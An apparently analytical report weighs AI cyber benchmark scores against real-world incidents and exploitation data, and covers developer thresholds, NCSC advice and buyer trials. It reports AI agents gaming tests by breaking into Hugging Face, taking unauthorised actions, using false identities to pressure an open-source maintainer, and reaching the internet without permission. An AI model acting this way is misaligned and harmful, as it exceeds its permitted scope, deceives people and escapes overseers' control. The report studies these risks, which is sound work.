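| ExploitBench: Mythos Preview took full control through 18 of 41 flaws | Yes, by 11 June |
| CyScenarioBench: Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs | Yes, by 11 June |
| AISI's simulated company network: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took it over consistently | Epoch AI gives no date |
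| FrontierCyber: GPT-5.6 Sol found new flaws in real products | Epoch AI gives no date |

The ExploitGym paper concludes that exploit building by AI agents is "no longer a hypothetical capability". Willison (2026) gives the paper's date in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Evidence already public a month before the break-in was enough to support Epoch AI's general point.

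However, the early results provide the least evidence about finding new flaws, a skill that the break-in required. In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the tester tells the agent about the flaw. Epoch AI noted in June that no public benchmark still had room to measure how well leading models find flaws in source code. At Hugging Face, the agents found new flaws, and according to OpenAI they did so without the source code. The FrontierCyber results would be better evidence of this skill, but they are among the undated results.

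The early scores were also fairly low, with Mythos 5 failing nearly two-thirds of its runs on CyScenarioBench. That doesn't count heavily against Epoch AI, because OpenAI was running many agents on 898 problems, and even a low success rate produces a success with enough attempts. A forecaster would have needed to know how many attempts the agents would make, which isn't part of a benchmark score.

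Scores also would not have shown that the agents would look for answers outside the test. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier approaches as they worked longer. The warning signs were in the logs of earlier tests. AISI's models had tried to cheat in about 8% to 14% of runs, and an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the May episode meant.

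Epoch AI doesn't cite anyone who had forecast the event itself. In May, AISI warned that British organisations would face growing risks "in the coming months", but added that its results didn't show how models would do against defended real systems. In June, Epoch AI warned that successful attacks could increase greatly if Mythos-level ability became widely available. Both warnings were about the right ability, and AISI's timing was good. But the first major break-in came from an unreleased model during a test designed to measure the danger.

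### Two weeks later, at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July, agents that AISI was testing also acted against real people and organisations, but without success. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents hadn't escaped. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorised.

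| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. A few actions had limited effects outside the test, but AISI found no evidence that they caused harm.

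Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both reliably take over AISI's simulated company network. Their failure against real people is some evidence of a gap between test results and the real world, especially because AISI's simulated networks have no users to deceive. But it is weaker evidence than 19 independent failures would be. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files that it had left behind. AISI also says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

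Impossible tasks probably played a part here too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But other agents broke the rules when the task was solvable, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

### Did attackers exploit more flaws?

Both July events began in tests with weakened safeguards, so they are weak evidence of what criminals were doing. If the spring's higher scores had quickly led to more harm, the number of flaws that attackers used should have risen faster. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found little sign of this in VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year.

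| VulnCheck's measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in published CVEs | | 45% over the previous six months |
| Flaws added to the exploited list | About 450 in the previous six months | 495, a rise of 10% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 | About 200 |
| Share exploited by the day of publication | 28.93% in 2025 | 23.43% |
| Median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days |

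The growth in exploited flaws looks like a continuation of the old trend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, 15% more than in 2024. These figures imply about 434 in the first half of 2025, so the 495 in the first half of 2026 was a rise of about 14%. But by then Mythos Preview had been out for less than three months, and only to selected organisations.

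VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws grew much faster in the second half of 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November. Another count, which stood at 97,664 the next morning, gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had grown by 1,363 in 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025. About 870 of the 2026 additions came in the four and a half months from the start of July, or more than 190 a month, compared with about 80 a month before then. The exploited share stayed near 1.4%, so exploited flaws were now increasing about as fast as published ones.

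It isn't clear how much of that jump reflects more attacks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, had counted only 674 exploited flaws for 2026 after eight months. If the counts are comparable, most of VulnCheck's increase came after August, and attackers may have become much busier in the autumn. But VulnCheck's own choices also affect its total. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how the company published a batch of flaws in medical records software on 8 November and put decoy computers running the software online. The first attacks came the next day, and VulnCheck added eight flaws to its list. The attack attempts were real, but the list would have been shorter without the decoys.

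Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which applies a stricter standard, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the Google report's main figures, including 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) describes the growth as almost 100%, but the monthly averages it quotes rose from 10.5 to 18, an increase of about 70%.

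Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, exploited flaws that were already public rose from between two and three a month to between six and seven. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, which had 22, according to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9. Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose more steeply, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, or four times as many per month. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn published flaws into attacks more quickly, but its counts don't show which attackers used AI.

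The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's median delay has shortened further since the summer. But a surge of new flaws can shorten the median even if no attacker gets faster. Suppose attackers exploit half of their flaws within a month of publication and the other half a year later. If publications suddenly double, the number exploited within a month doubles at once, while those exploited after a year still come from the previous, smaller year. Two-thirds of newly exploited flaws are then less than a month old, up from half. Recorded Future's average time to exploitation fell from 72 hours to 24, according to Carrier Management, but that average must cover a much narrower set of flaws than VulnCheck's median of 80 days.

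Published flaws (CVEs) grew faster than a formal forecast predicted. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave a median forecast of about 59,000 CVEs for 2026 and an upper limit of about 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Its mid-year forecast was still only about 66,000, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). In June, Epoch AI wrote that serious flaws at 21 large organisations, which in May were 262% above the 2025 level, would probably keep rising, but it didn't say by how much. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth to causes other than AI, such as organisations clearing backlogs, though VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of it to AI.

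### Why harm may have lagged

Attacks may have increased more than the first-half figures suggest, because confirming them takes time. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the exploitation-tracking firm KEVIntel, says in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them all* (2026) that CISA's list is authoritative but incomplete, and that the agency's size can slow it down. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws on its decoys, and CISA had listed 12 of those. Researchers have also had less time to find evidence of attacks on flaws from early 2026 than on flaws from 2024, so the steady figure of about 200 within a month is probably an underestimate for 2026. Slow confirmation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it also affected the lists in earlier years.

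Attackers may also have little need for the new abilities because simpler methods still work. The operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August relied mostly on stolen logins and unpatched software, and in Google's data most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. In ITPro, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two other explanations for the small rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find important new flaws, or attackers may be finding many and keeping them secret. Povolny prefers the first, but AI Central reports that in August researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found two severe flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites.

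Defenders got the strongest models first, and Epoch AI judged in July that those models' effect on security had so far been mainly positive. The benefit may be larger than public records show, since Google notes that cloud companies often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE number. But a flaw that a defender finds can help attackers once it is public. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication. Five more groups were exploiting it within a week.

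Restricted access would explain why the highest scores had so little visible effect. Models with reduced safeguards did cause a serious breach at Hugging Face, although no criminal was involved. How long the restrictions can hold back attackers depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. AISI found that the best ones were 6 to 10 months behind closed models through most of 2025, but that the gap had since narrowed to 4 to 7 months. At that pace, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was released in April, would arrive between August and November 2026. However, AISI measured the gap against models from before the spring jump and warns that it doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

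Epoch AI's index gives a rough estimate of when an open model would match Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, which would have reached the same ability in November. An open model that stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend would get there between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months widens that range to between November 2026 and December 2027. In its August report, OpenAI said it expected open models to reach comparable ability "soon".

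The four explanations predict different things for 2027.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow confirmation | The counts for flaws published in 2026 keep growing, whatever new models appear | Those counts grow no more than earlier years' counts did at the same age |
| No need for new methods | More attacks use stolen logins and published flaws as costs fall, with little change in zero-days | Zero-day attacks rise sharply |
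| Defenders gain first | Attackers use a smaller share of new flaws, especially in software with paid maintainers | The share stays level or rises as disclosures grow |
| Restricted access | Zero-day attacks and break-ins at well-defended companies rise soon after an open model matches Mythos Preview | Such a model appears and neither rises |

More than one of these can be true at once. The 1.4% share in November counts somewhat against the idea that defenders gain first. However, Zero Day Clock warns against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The number of zero-day attacks is the best way to tell restricted access from a lack of need. But there are only about 11 a month, so one busy month could look like a trend, and the evidence would need to cover several months after a strong open model appears.

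## How do developers and governments weigh the two together?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and governments have to decide what to advise, before anyone can check predictions like these. They have test results and a partial record of attacks, which can conflict. They can use probability theory to weigh the two. This still requires guesses, but it shows which ones matter most.

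### How far should one result move a belief?

A piece of evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the evidence leaves the probability unchanged. Applying the ratio means converting the starting probability to odds, multiplying the odds by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

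Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can break into a defended network, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. All the numbers in this example are invented. A model with this ability would solve a simulated network 90% of the time, while a model without it would still solve one 30% of the time, because simulated networks usually have nobody defending them. If the model solves the simulated network, the odds therefore triple to 0.75, and the probability rises to about 43%.

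Now suppose investigators confirm a real break-in by the model. Even if the model is capable of one, the chance of a confirmed case in a given year might be only 10%, since few attackers may have access and most attacks go unrecorded. If the model isn't capable, a confirmed case could only be a mistake by the investigators, which might happen 0.2% of the time. A confirmed case is therefore 50 times as likely if the model is capable, which raises the probability that it is from 20% to about 93%.

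| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solves the simulated network | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Model fails to solve it | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Investigators confirm an incident | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 93% |
| No confirmed incident in the period | 90% | 99.8% | 0.90 | 18% |

A test result can greatly raise or lower an analyst's estimate of how dangerous a model is. An incident can raise that estimate much further, but a lack of incidents barely lowers it, because a year without recorded attacks is nearly as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. A developer that cites the lack of recorded attacks is therefore offering very weak evidence of safety, while one that cites a model's failure on a test may be offering quite strong evidence, if the testers gave the model a fair chance.

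Every input is a guess, but some affect the result more than others. Halving the 10% chance of a confirmed incident lowers the result only from 93% to 86%, while raising the 0.2% error rate to 2% lowers it from 93% to 56%. Investigators could plausibly be wrong that often, for instance by crediting a model with steps that a person carried out. The result therefore depends more on how carefully they establish what the AI did than on how often they find cases. For the simulated network, the 30% is the weakest number, because to measure it testers would need models they knew couldn't break into defended networks, and they could know that only by letting the models try.

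The same evidence carries different weight for the claim that attackers are doing this at scale. The assumed starting probability is again 20%. If attackers are using a model this way, it can very probably solve the simulated network, say 95% of the time. But a model may well solve it even if no criminal has access to it, say 60% of the time, so success raises the probability only to 28%.

A published incident is now much weaker evidence, and the absence of published incidents is much stronger evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 6 in every 1,000 attacks using AI reach the public record. A wave of 400 attacks would then produce at least one published case about 91% of the time, compared with about 30% for 60 isolated attacks. A published case is therefore about three times as likely if there is a wave, so finding one raises the probability of a wave to 43%, while finding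 none lowers it to about 3%. The break-in at Hugging Face is an extreme case because it was strong evidence of what AI agents could do to a defended company but almost no evidence of what criminals were doing.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

Developers don't publish calculations like these. They set capability thresholds in advance and commit to stronger protections when a model reaches one. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework has two levels for cyber security, each with two conditions, and a model reaches a level by meeting either condition.

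| Level | Either condition is enough |
|---|---|
| High | The model automates attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations |
| Critical | The model finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and builds working exploits for them without human intervention, or it devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal |

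A hardened target is one that its owner has set up to resist attack. Both levels describe what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to do so.

OpenAI released its first High model in February 2026 and also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

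"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard than "probably true", since an analyst who thought the claim only 20% likely could not rule it out. OpenAI accepted the burden of extra security on the basis of that lower standard, which makes sense if wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe would do far more damage than a few weeks' delay.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI based the decision on public and private benchmarks and expert-led assessments. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak support for the rating, because that benchmark gives the agent the flaw and the Critical definition concerns previously unknown flaws. During OpenAI's newer version of the test, however, the model found and used two zero-days. In the expert-led assessments, it built a complete attack from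 unknown flaws in a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

The rating seems to contradict Irregular's judgement that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, since both conditions in the rating's definition use the word "hardened". Part of the disagreement may come from the word itself. A browser with its normal protections is hardened by most standards, but Irregular's judgement covered only "fully" hardened targets, and Irregular did not define that term. The tests also differed, because Irregular had switched off the browser's outer barrier, while in OpenAI's assessment the model got past it.

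Irregular's results leave little doubt that Astra had reached the High level. For example, the model found an unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used database and exploited it to run its own commands on the server. It is less clear whether Astra had reached Critical, which depends on terms that OpenAI didn't define precisely. The definition refers to "many" systems, but the September post gives detailed evidence for only one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", whereas the post summarises the threshold as working without a person "guiding each step". A model that needed an expert's help two or three times would meet the post's version of the threshold but arguably not the definition's. The post describes the assessments as expert-led but doesn't report how much the experts steered the model.

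OpenAI's rating looks better supported in hindsight. In December the same model took over AISI's Zero Energy network when given only a goal. That is close to the second Critical condition, although the model started with access to the network and faced no human defenders.

### What incidents change

The Hugging Face break-in affected OpenAI's protections much more than its ratings. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. It also built a new test based on the incident, placing decoy security systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The new test measures a model's disposition to break rules, whereas the older benchmarks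 had scored only its ability.

On 7 August, less than three weeks after announcing that its own models had carried out the attack, OpenAI repeated that Sol was High, not Critical. That rating is defensible because Sol played only a smaller part in the attack. But the attack looks a good deal like the second Critical condition, because the agents used at least three unknown flaws against a company with working defences, and nobody told them to attack it. Neither of the two posts on Astra explains why a model that took part should keep the same rating.

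Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds don't mention incidents either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies and OpenAI, lists its members' thresholds as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

- Anthropic's threshold was the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.
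- Google DeepMind's threshold was enough "uplift", meaning help beyond what an attacker already has, with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to needing real-world evidence, since nobody can estimate additional harm without knowing how much harm attackers already cause.

The Forum does give incidents a role, but at an earlier stage, when developers write threat models describing who might attack, how, and where AI would help. It recommends building these threat models partly from past disasters, such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, and updating them as new incident reports arrive. Incidents therefore help developers choose what to test. The Forum then recommends using the combined results of many tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results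 is enough.

This division makes sense because a developer has to rate a model before release, when outsiders have had no chance to misuse it. The model will have no recorded incidents whether or not it is dangerous, so their absence is no evidence either way. Incidents with earlier models are still useful, but they show more about what attackers wanted from AI than about what the new model can do.

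The arrangement works only if developers update their threat models, and they seem to have been slow to do so for expert, well-funded attackers. The Forum reports that most thresholds concern help for people with little skill, and that companies generally say little about how expert, well-funded groups would use AI. Yet the most serious attacker in Anthropic's study of banned accounts was a state-sponsored group. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They think companies concentrate on rare, spectacular abilities, such as taking over a fully patched company network, and may overlook steady improvements in the ordinary methods that most attackers use.

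Jackson and colleagues also object to vague words like "significant" and "meaningful", which let a company change its own threshold. Some companies have set more exact thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta specified flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that number. A numerical threshold doesn't guarantee a good decision, but outsiders can at least check whether a company has kept to it.

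### From benchmark scores to an estimate of harm

Murray and colleagues tried to replace a single threshold between safe and dangerous with an estimate of yearly damage in dollars. They derive the four factors in their formula (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) from a benchmark score in six steps.

1. They choose scenarios, nine in all, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. In one, a criminal group attacks a small company through a program exposed to the internet, steals its files, encrypts them and demands a ransom.
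2. They split each attack into stages, using the 14 aims in the ATT&CK catalogue. A stage stays in the model only if failing at it would end the attack.
3. They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. These starting figures come from threat reports, law enforcement, past cases and an expert's review.
4. They pick a benchmark for each factor. Cybench covers those that call for code-breaking or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench covers the exploitation of software in everyday use. They rank the tasks in each benchmark from easiest to hardest.
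5. They ask experts what would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them.
6. They combine the answers by simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies them to get a yearly loss, and repeats. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts were.

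The chance that the whole attack succeeds is a product over its stages:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

$s_i$ means success at stage *i*, and *B* is the benchmark result. Each expert judges a stage assuming the attacker has completed the previous one.

An expert might estimate that a ransomware group gets through the breach stage 20% of the time without AI, and 30% of the time with an AI that can solve the middle task on BountyBench. If nothing else changes, expected losses rise by half. Murray and colleagues state that no objective data link a benchmark score to any factor in the risk model, so the increase from 20% to 30% rests entirely on the expert's judgment.

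The choice of expert is therefore important. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, with a group discussion and a second round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary specialists. On the one scenario that both estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its figures for the number of attackers or amount of damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times the AI's.

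In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm. It lowered the estimate for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, which is odd because attackers can choose not to use a tool that slows them down. Murray and colleagues attribute the decrease partly to the AI estimators, which often gave narrower ranges than the starting figures and so excluded rare, very expensive outcomes. The method helps expose such problems because anyone can look up the number that caused them.

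Benchmarks also limit the method. No suitable benchmark measured the ability to deceive people, so the researchers used hacking scores instead. Mythos Preview already has a perfect score on Cybench, so a risk model tied to that benchmark can't reflect any further improvement. The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it.

### Evidence as a network

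Murray and colleagues arranged their factors as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones influence others. Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks more broadly, to estimate how close a model is to a threshold and update that estimate as evidence arrives.

Each quantity is a node with a few possible states. In the phishing example, one node covers how well AI writes and another how well a company's email filter works. Both influence whether an employee opens a malicious message. Every node with arrows leading into it needs a table of probabilities for each combination of states. Once the tables are complete, an analyst can fix any node at its observed state, and software recalculates all the others.

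The likelihood ratio example is a small network. "The model can break into a defended network" is one node, with arrows to "solves the simulated network" and "investigators confirm an incident". The network becomes more useful if the chance of a confirmed incident also depends on access. For example, a capable model might produce a confirmed incident within a year 10% of the time if only vetted customers can use it and 60% of the time if anyone can download it. After a year with no incident, the 20% starting belief would fall to 18% in the restricted case and to 9% in the open one. The network shows why a year without incidents is stronger evidence in the open case, and an analyst who disagrees can point to the exact number to change.

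A Bayesian network also guards against counting evidence twice. If a model solves two simulated computer networks that both lack defenders, it may have solved them for the same reason, so the second success adds much less evidence than the first. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each success would raise the probability from 20% to 69%, which would be too high. An analyst can represent the overlap by giving both tests a shared parent node, such as "succeeds only when there are no defenders".

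Expert judgement enters at nearly every point, because people choose the nodes, draw the arrows and supply any probabilities missing from the data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of imagined cases, so that real cases can gradually outweigh it. Say an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, and the analyst judges that this deserves the weight of ten cases, three of them successes. If investigators then observe 40 real attempts, of which four succeed, the combined estimate is 7 out of 50, or 14%. If the analyst had given the expert's estimate the weight of 100 cases, it would still outweigh the real ones, and the combined estimate would be 24%.

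Incidents can also be used to test the network. Jackson and colleagues propose giving it only the information available before an event, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, and checking whether it predicts the event. This test is sensible but slow, because analysts would need many predictions to tell a good network from a bad one, and recorded attacks are few and unrepresentative. If the network had given the campaign a 10% chance, for example, the campaign's occurrence would not prove the network wrong, since about one in ten events given that chance should happen.

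The proposal is still mostly a plan. Jackson and colleagues built only small trial networks and found no standard method for turning a test score into a probability, a gap that Murray and colleagues filled with expert opinion. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics.

### Letting recorded attacks choose the tests

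In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used records of real-world activity to develop tests. They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, which Google's threat investigators had catalogued. The attempts included researching a target, improving fraudulent emails and adding features to malicious code.

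From these and from general databases of cyber attacks, they selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. They favoured types that occur often, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. They then looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that require a lot of time, money or skill from attackers. To find these, they used detailed records of past break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, and expert estimates of the relative resources each stage required in historical cases. Finally, they chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks.

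Rodriguez and colleagues want to track what it costs an attacker to carry out a basket of attacks that really happen, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods that people really buy. A model that makes an already cheap stage of an attack cheaper hardly changes the total, while one that removes an expensive stage could bring in many new attackers.

This exposed a gap in the existing tests. Researchers had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected gathering information, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model Google tested, did best in one of the neglected areas, solving 40% of the challenges on staying hidden and covering its tracks, against 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws. The model was weak by later standards, and by September 2026 the pattern had reversed. GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploiting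 flaws than at evasion on Irregular's short tasks, although these are different tests. A bottleneck identified in 2025 may therefore have disappeared by the following year, so the basket needs regular revision.

The record can also mislead the people who choose the tests. Part of the 12,000-case collection shows how state-backed groups used Google's own Gemini, so it reflects what those users thought to ask a chatbot at the time. It can't contain attacks that no one had yet thought of or that investigators had missed. For example, the software GTG-1002 used to automate its campaign later in 2025 doesn't fit any single type of attack on the list. Murray and colleagues, who started from the same seven types, found that some of them describe only part of an attack. Phishing, for instance, covers how an intruder gets in but not what happens next. Real cases are a good guide to which known problems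 to test, but testers also need some tests for attacks that have never happened.

### How the NCSC used the Zero Energy result

Most of the organisations the NCSC advises have no AI models to rate or release. In 2026 it reacted differently to the two kinds of evidence. In August, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the incidents involving models under test a "serious reminder" of the risks. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) quotes him as asking for strong safeguards and real-time oversight in AI development and use. In December, after two models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC addressed the owners of ordinary networks.

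Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up in a post that Help Net Security summarises. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. The test alone would not support that, so Haigh also drew on what the NCSC knows about the security it commonly finds in British organisations. The simulated network had no defenders but may be better protected than many real ones, so an attack that works on it would probably also work on a badly protected real network that nobody is monitoring.

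Haigh also expects attackers to have access to models that match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that downloadable models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Astra was released in September 2026, so this could happen as early as January to March if the gap holds. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

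The practical advice has four main parts:

- Take systems off the public internet unless they need to be there, and keep a list of what remains and who is responsible for it.
- Repair flaws within hours, not days, and replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can update or monitor.
- Watch continuously for signs of a break-in, and plan how to isolate affected systems and recover while keeping essential services running.
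- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to a person's device, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

In Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new and that only the urgency has changed. That makes it much easier to justify than withholding a model. Patching quickly and keeping backups also protect a company against human criminals, so the effort isn't wasted if the NCSC has overestimated AI. Speed is the hard part, because many small organisations can't repair a flaw within hours and a rushed update can stop a system from working.

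Haigh did not infer from the result that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and wrote that it is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy had no such team, so the result was about equally likely whether or not a model could evade one. The NCSC could still recommend continuous monitoring, because a model's success on an unmonitored network gives other organisations a reason to monitor theirs.

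## How do buyers use scores and incidents?

Organisations that follow the NCSC's advice to repair flaws within hours and monitor their networks continuously may want to buy AI tools for the work. They first need to know whether a tool will find flaws or stop attacks on their own systems (its security capability) and whether an attacker could misuse it or break into it (its resistance to attack). For example, an agent that a hospital buys to stop fraudulent emails could be very good at spotting fraud and still obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email.

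### From a test score to alarms on real code

Suppose a tool catches 90% of flawed pieces of code and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. A tester tries it on 1,000 pieces, half of them flawed. A buyer then runs it on 10,000 pieces of its own code, 10 of them flawed.

| | Test | Buyer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed pieces | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| Flaws caught | 450 | 9 |
| Sound pieces wrongly flagged | 5 | about 100 |
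| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 8% |

The tool is equally good in both cases. Its alarms are worth less on the buyer's code because there is far more sound code for it to be wrong about. If *c* is the share of flaws that the tool catches, *w* the share of sound pieces that it wrongly flags and *b* the share of pieces that are flawed (the base rate), then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + w\,(1-b)}$$

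Catching more flaws hardly helps, because even if the tool caught all 10, only about 9% of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09% would make half the alarms right. A buyer with mostly sound code should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate first, but many benchmarks don't measure it. CyberGym and CVE-Bench, for example, consist of known flaws, so they can't show how often a model would raise an alarm over sound code.

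A second check also helps. If an independent reviewer with the same error rates examined all 109 alarms, about eight real flaws and one false alarm would remain. About 89% of the remaining alarms would then be right, but the reviewer would have wrongly dismissed one real flaw. A second copy of the same model would help less because it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

The system on sale may also differ from the one the developer tested. OpenAI notes that the Astra results it published in September reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive work, not the default product. It also expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at launch. A company that bought ordinary access because of the published scores could therefore find the product less useful than it expected.

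The users may differ as well. Sleeba and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, reviewed cyber security benchmarks with police officers in mind, since officers with little technical training are often the first to respond to a reported attack. They may ask vague questions or destroy evidence by switching off a computer at the wrong moment. Sleeba and Nath conclude that existing benchmarks don't test whether a model copes with untrained users or helps them preserve evidence, so a police force can't tell from a high score whether a model would suit its officers.

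### Trials on an organisation's own systems

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by trying the tool on its own systems. Two British government bodies have published the results of such trials.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, ran weekly sessions for a month in which staff from nine government organisations used leading models to search the government's public code. Each team built its own tools. One team passed every collection of code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked the results. Another ran traditional scanning software first and had models investigate what it found. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for the model.

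According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the teams identified 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. The organisations have fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

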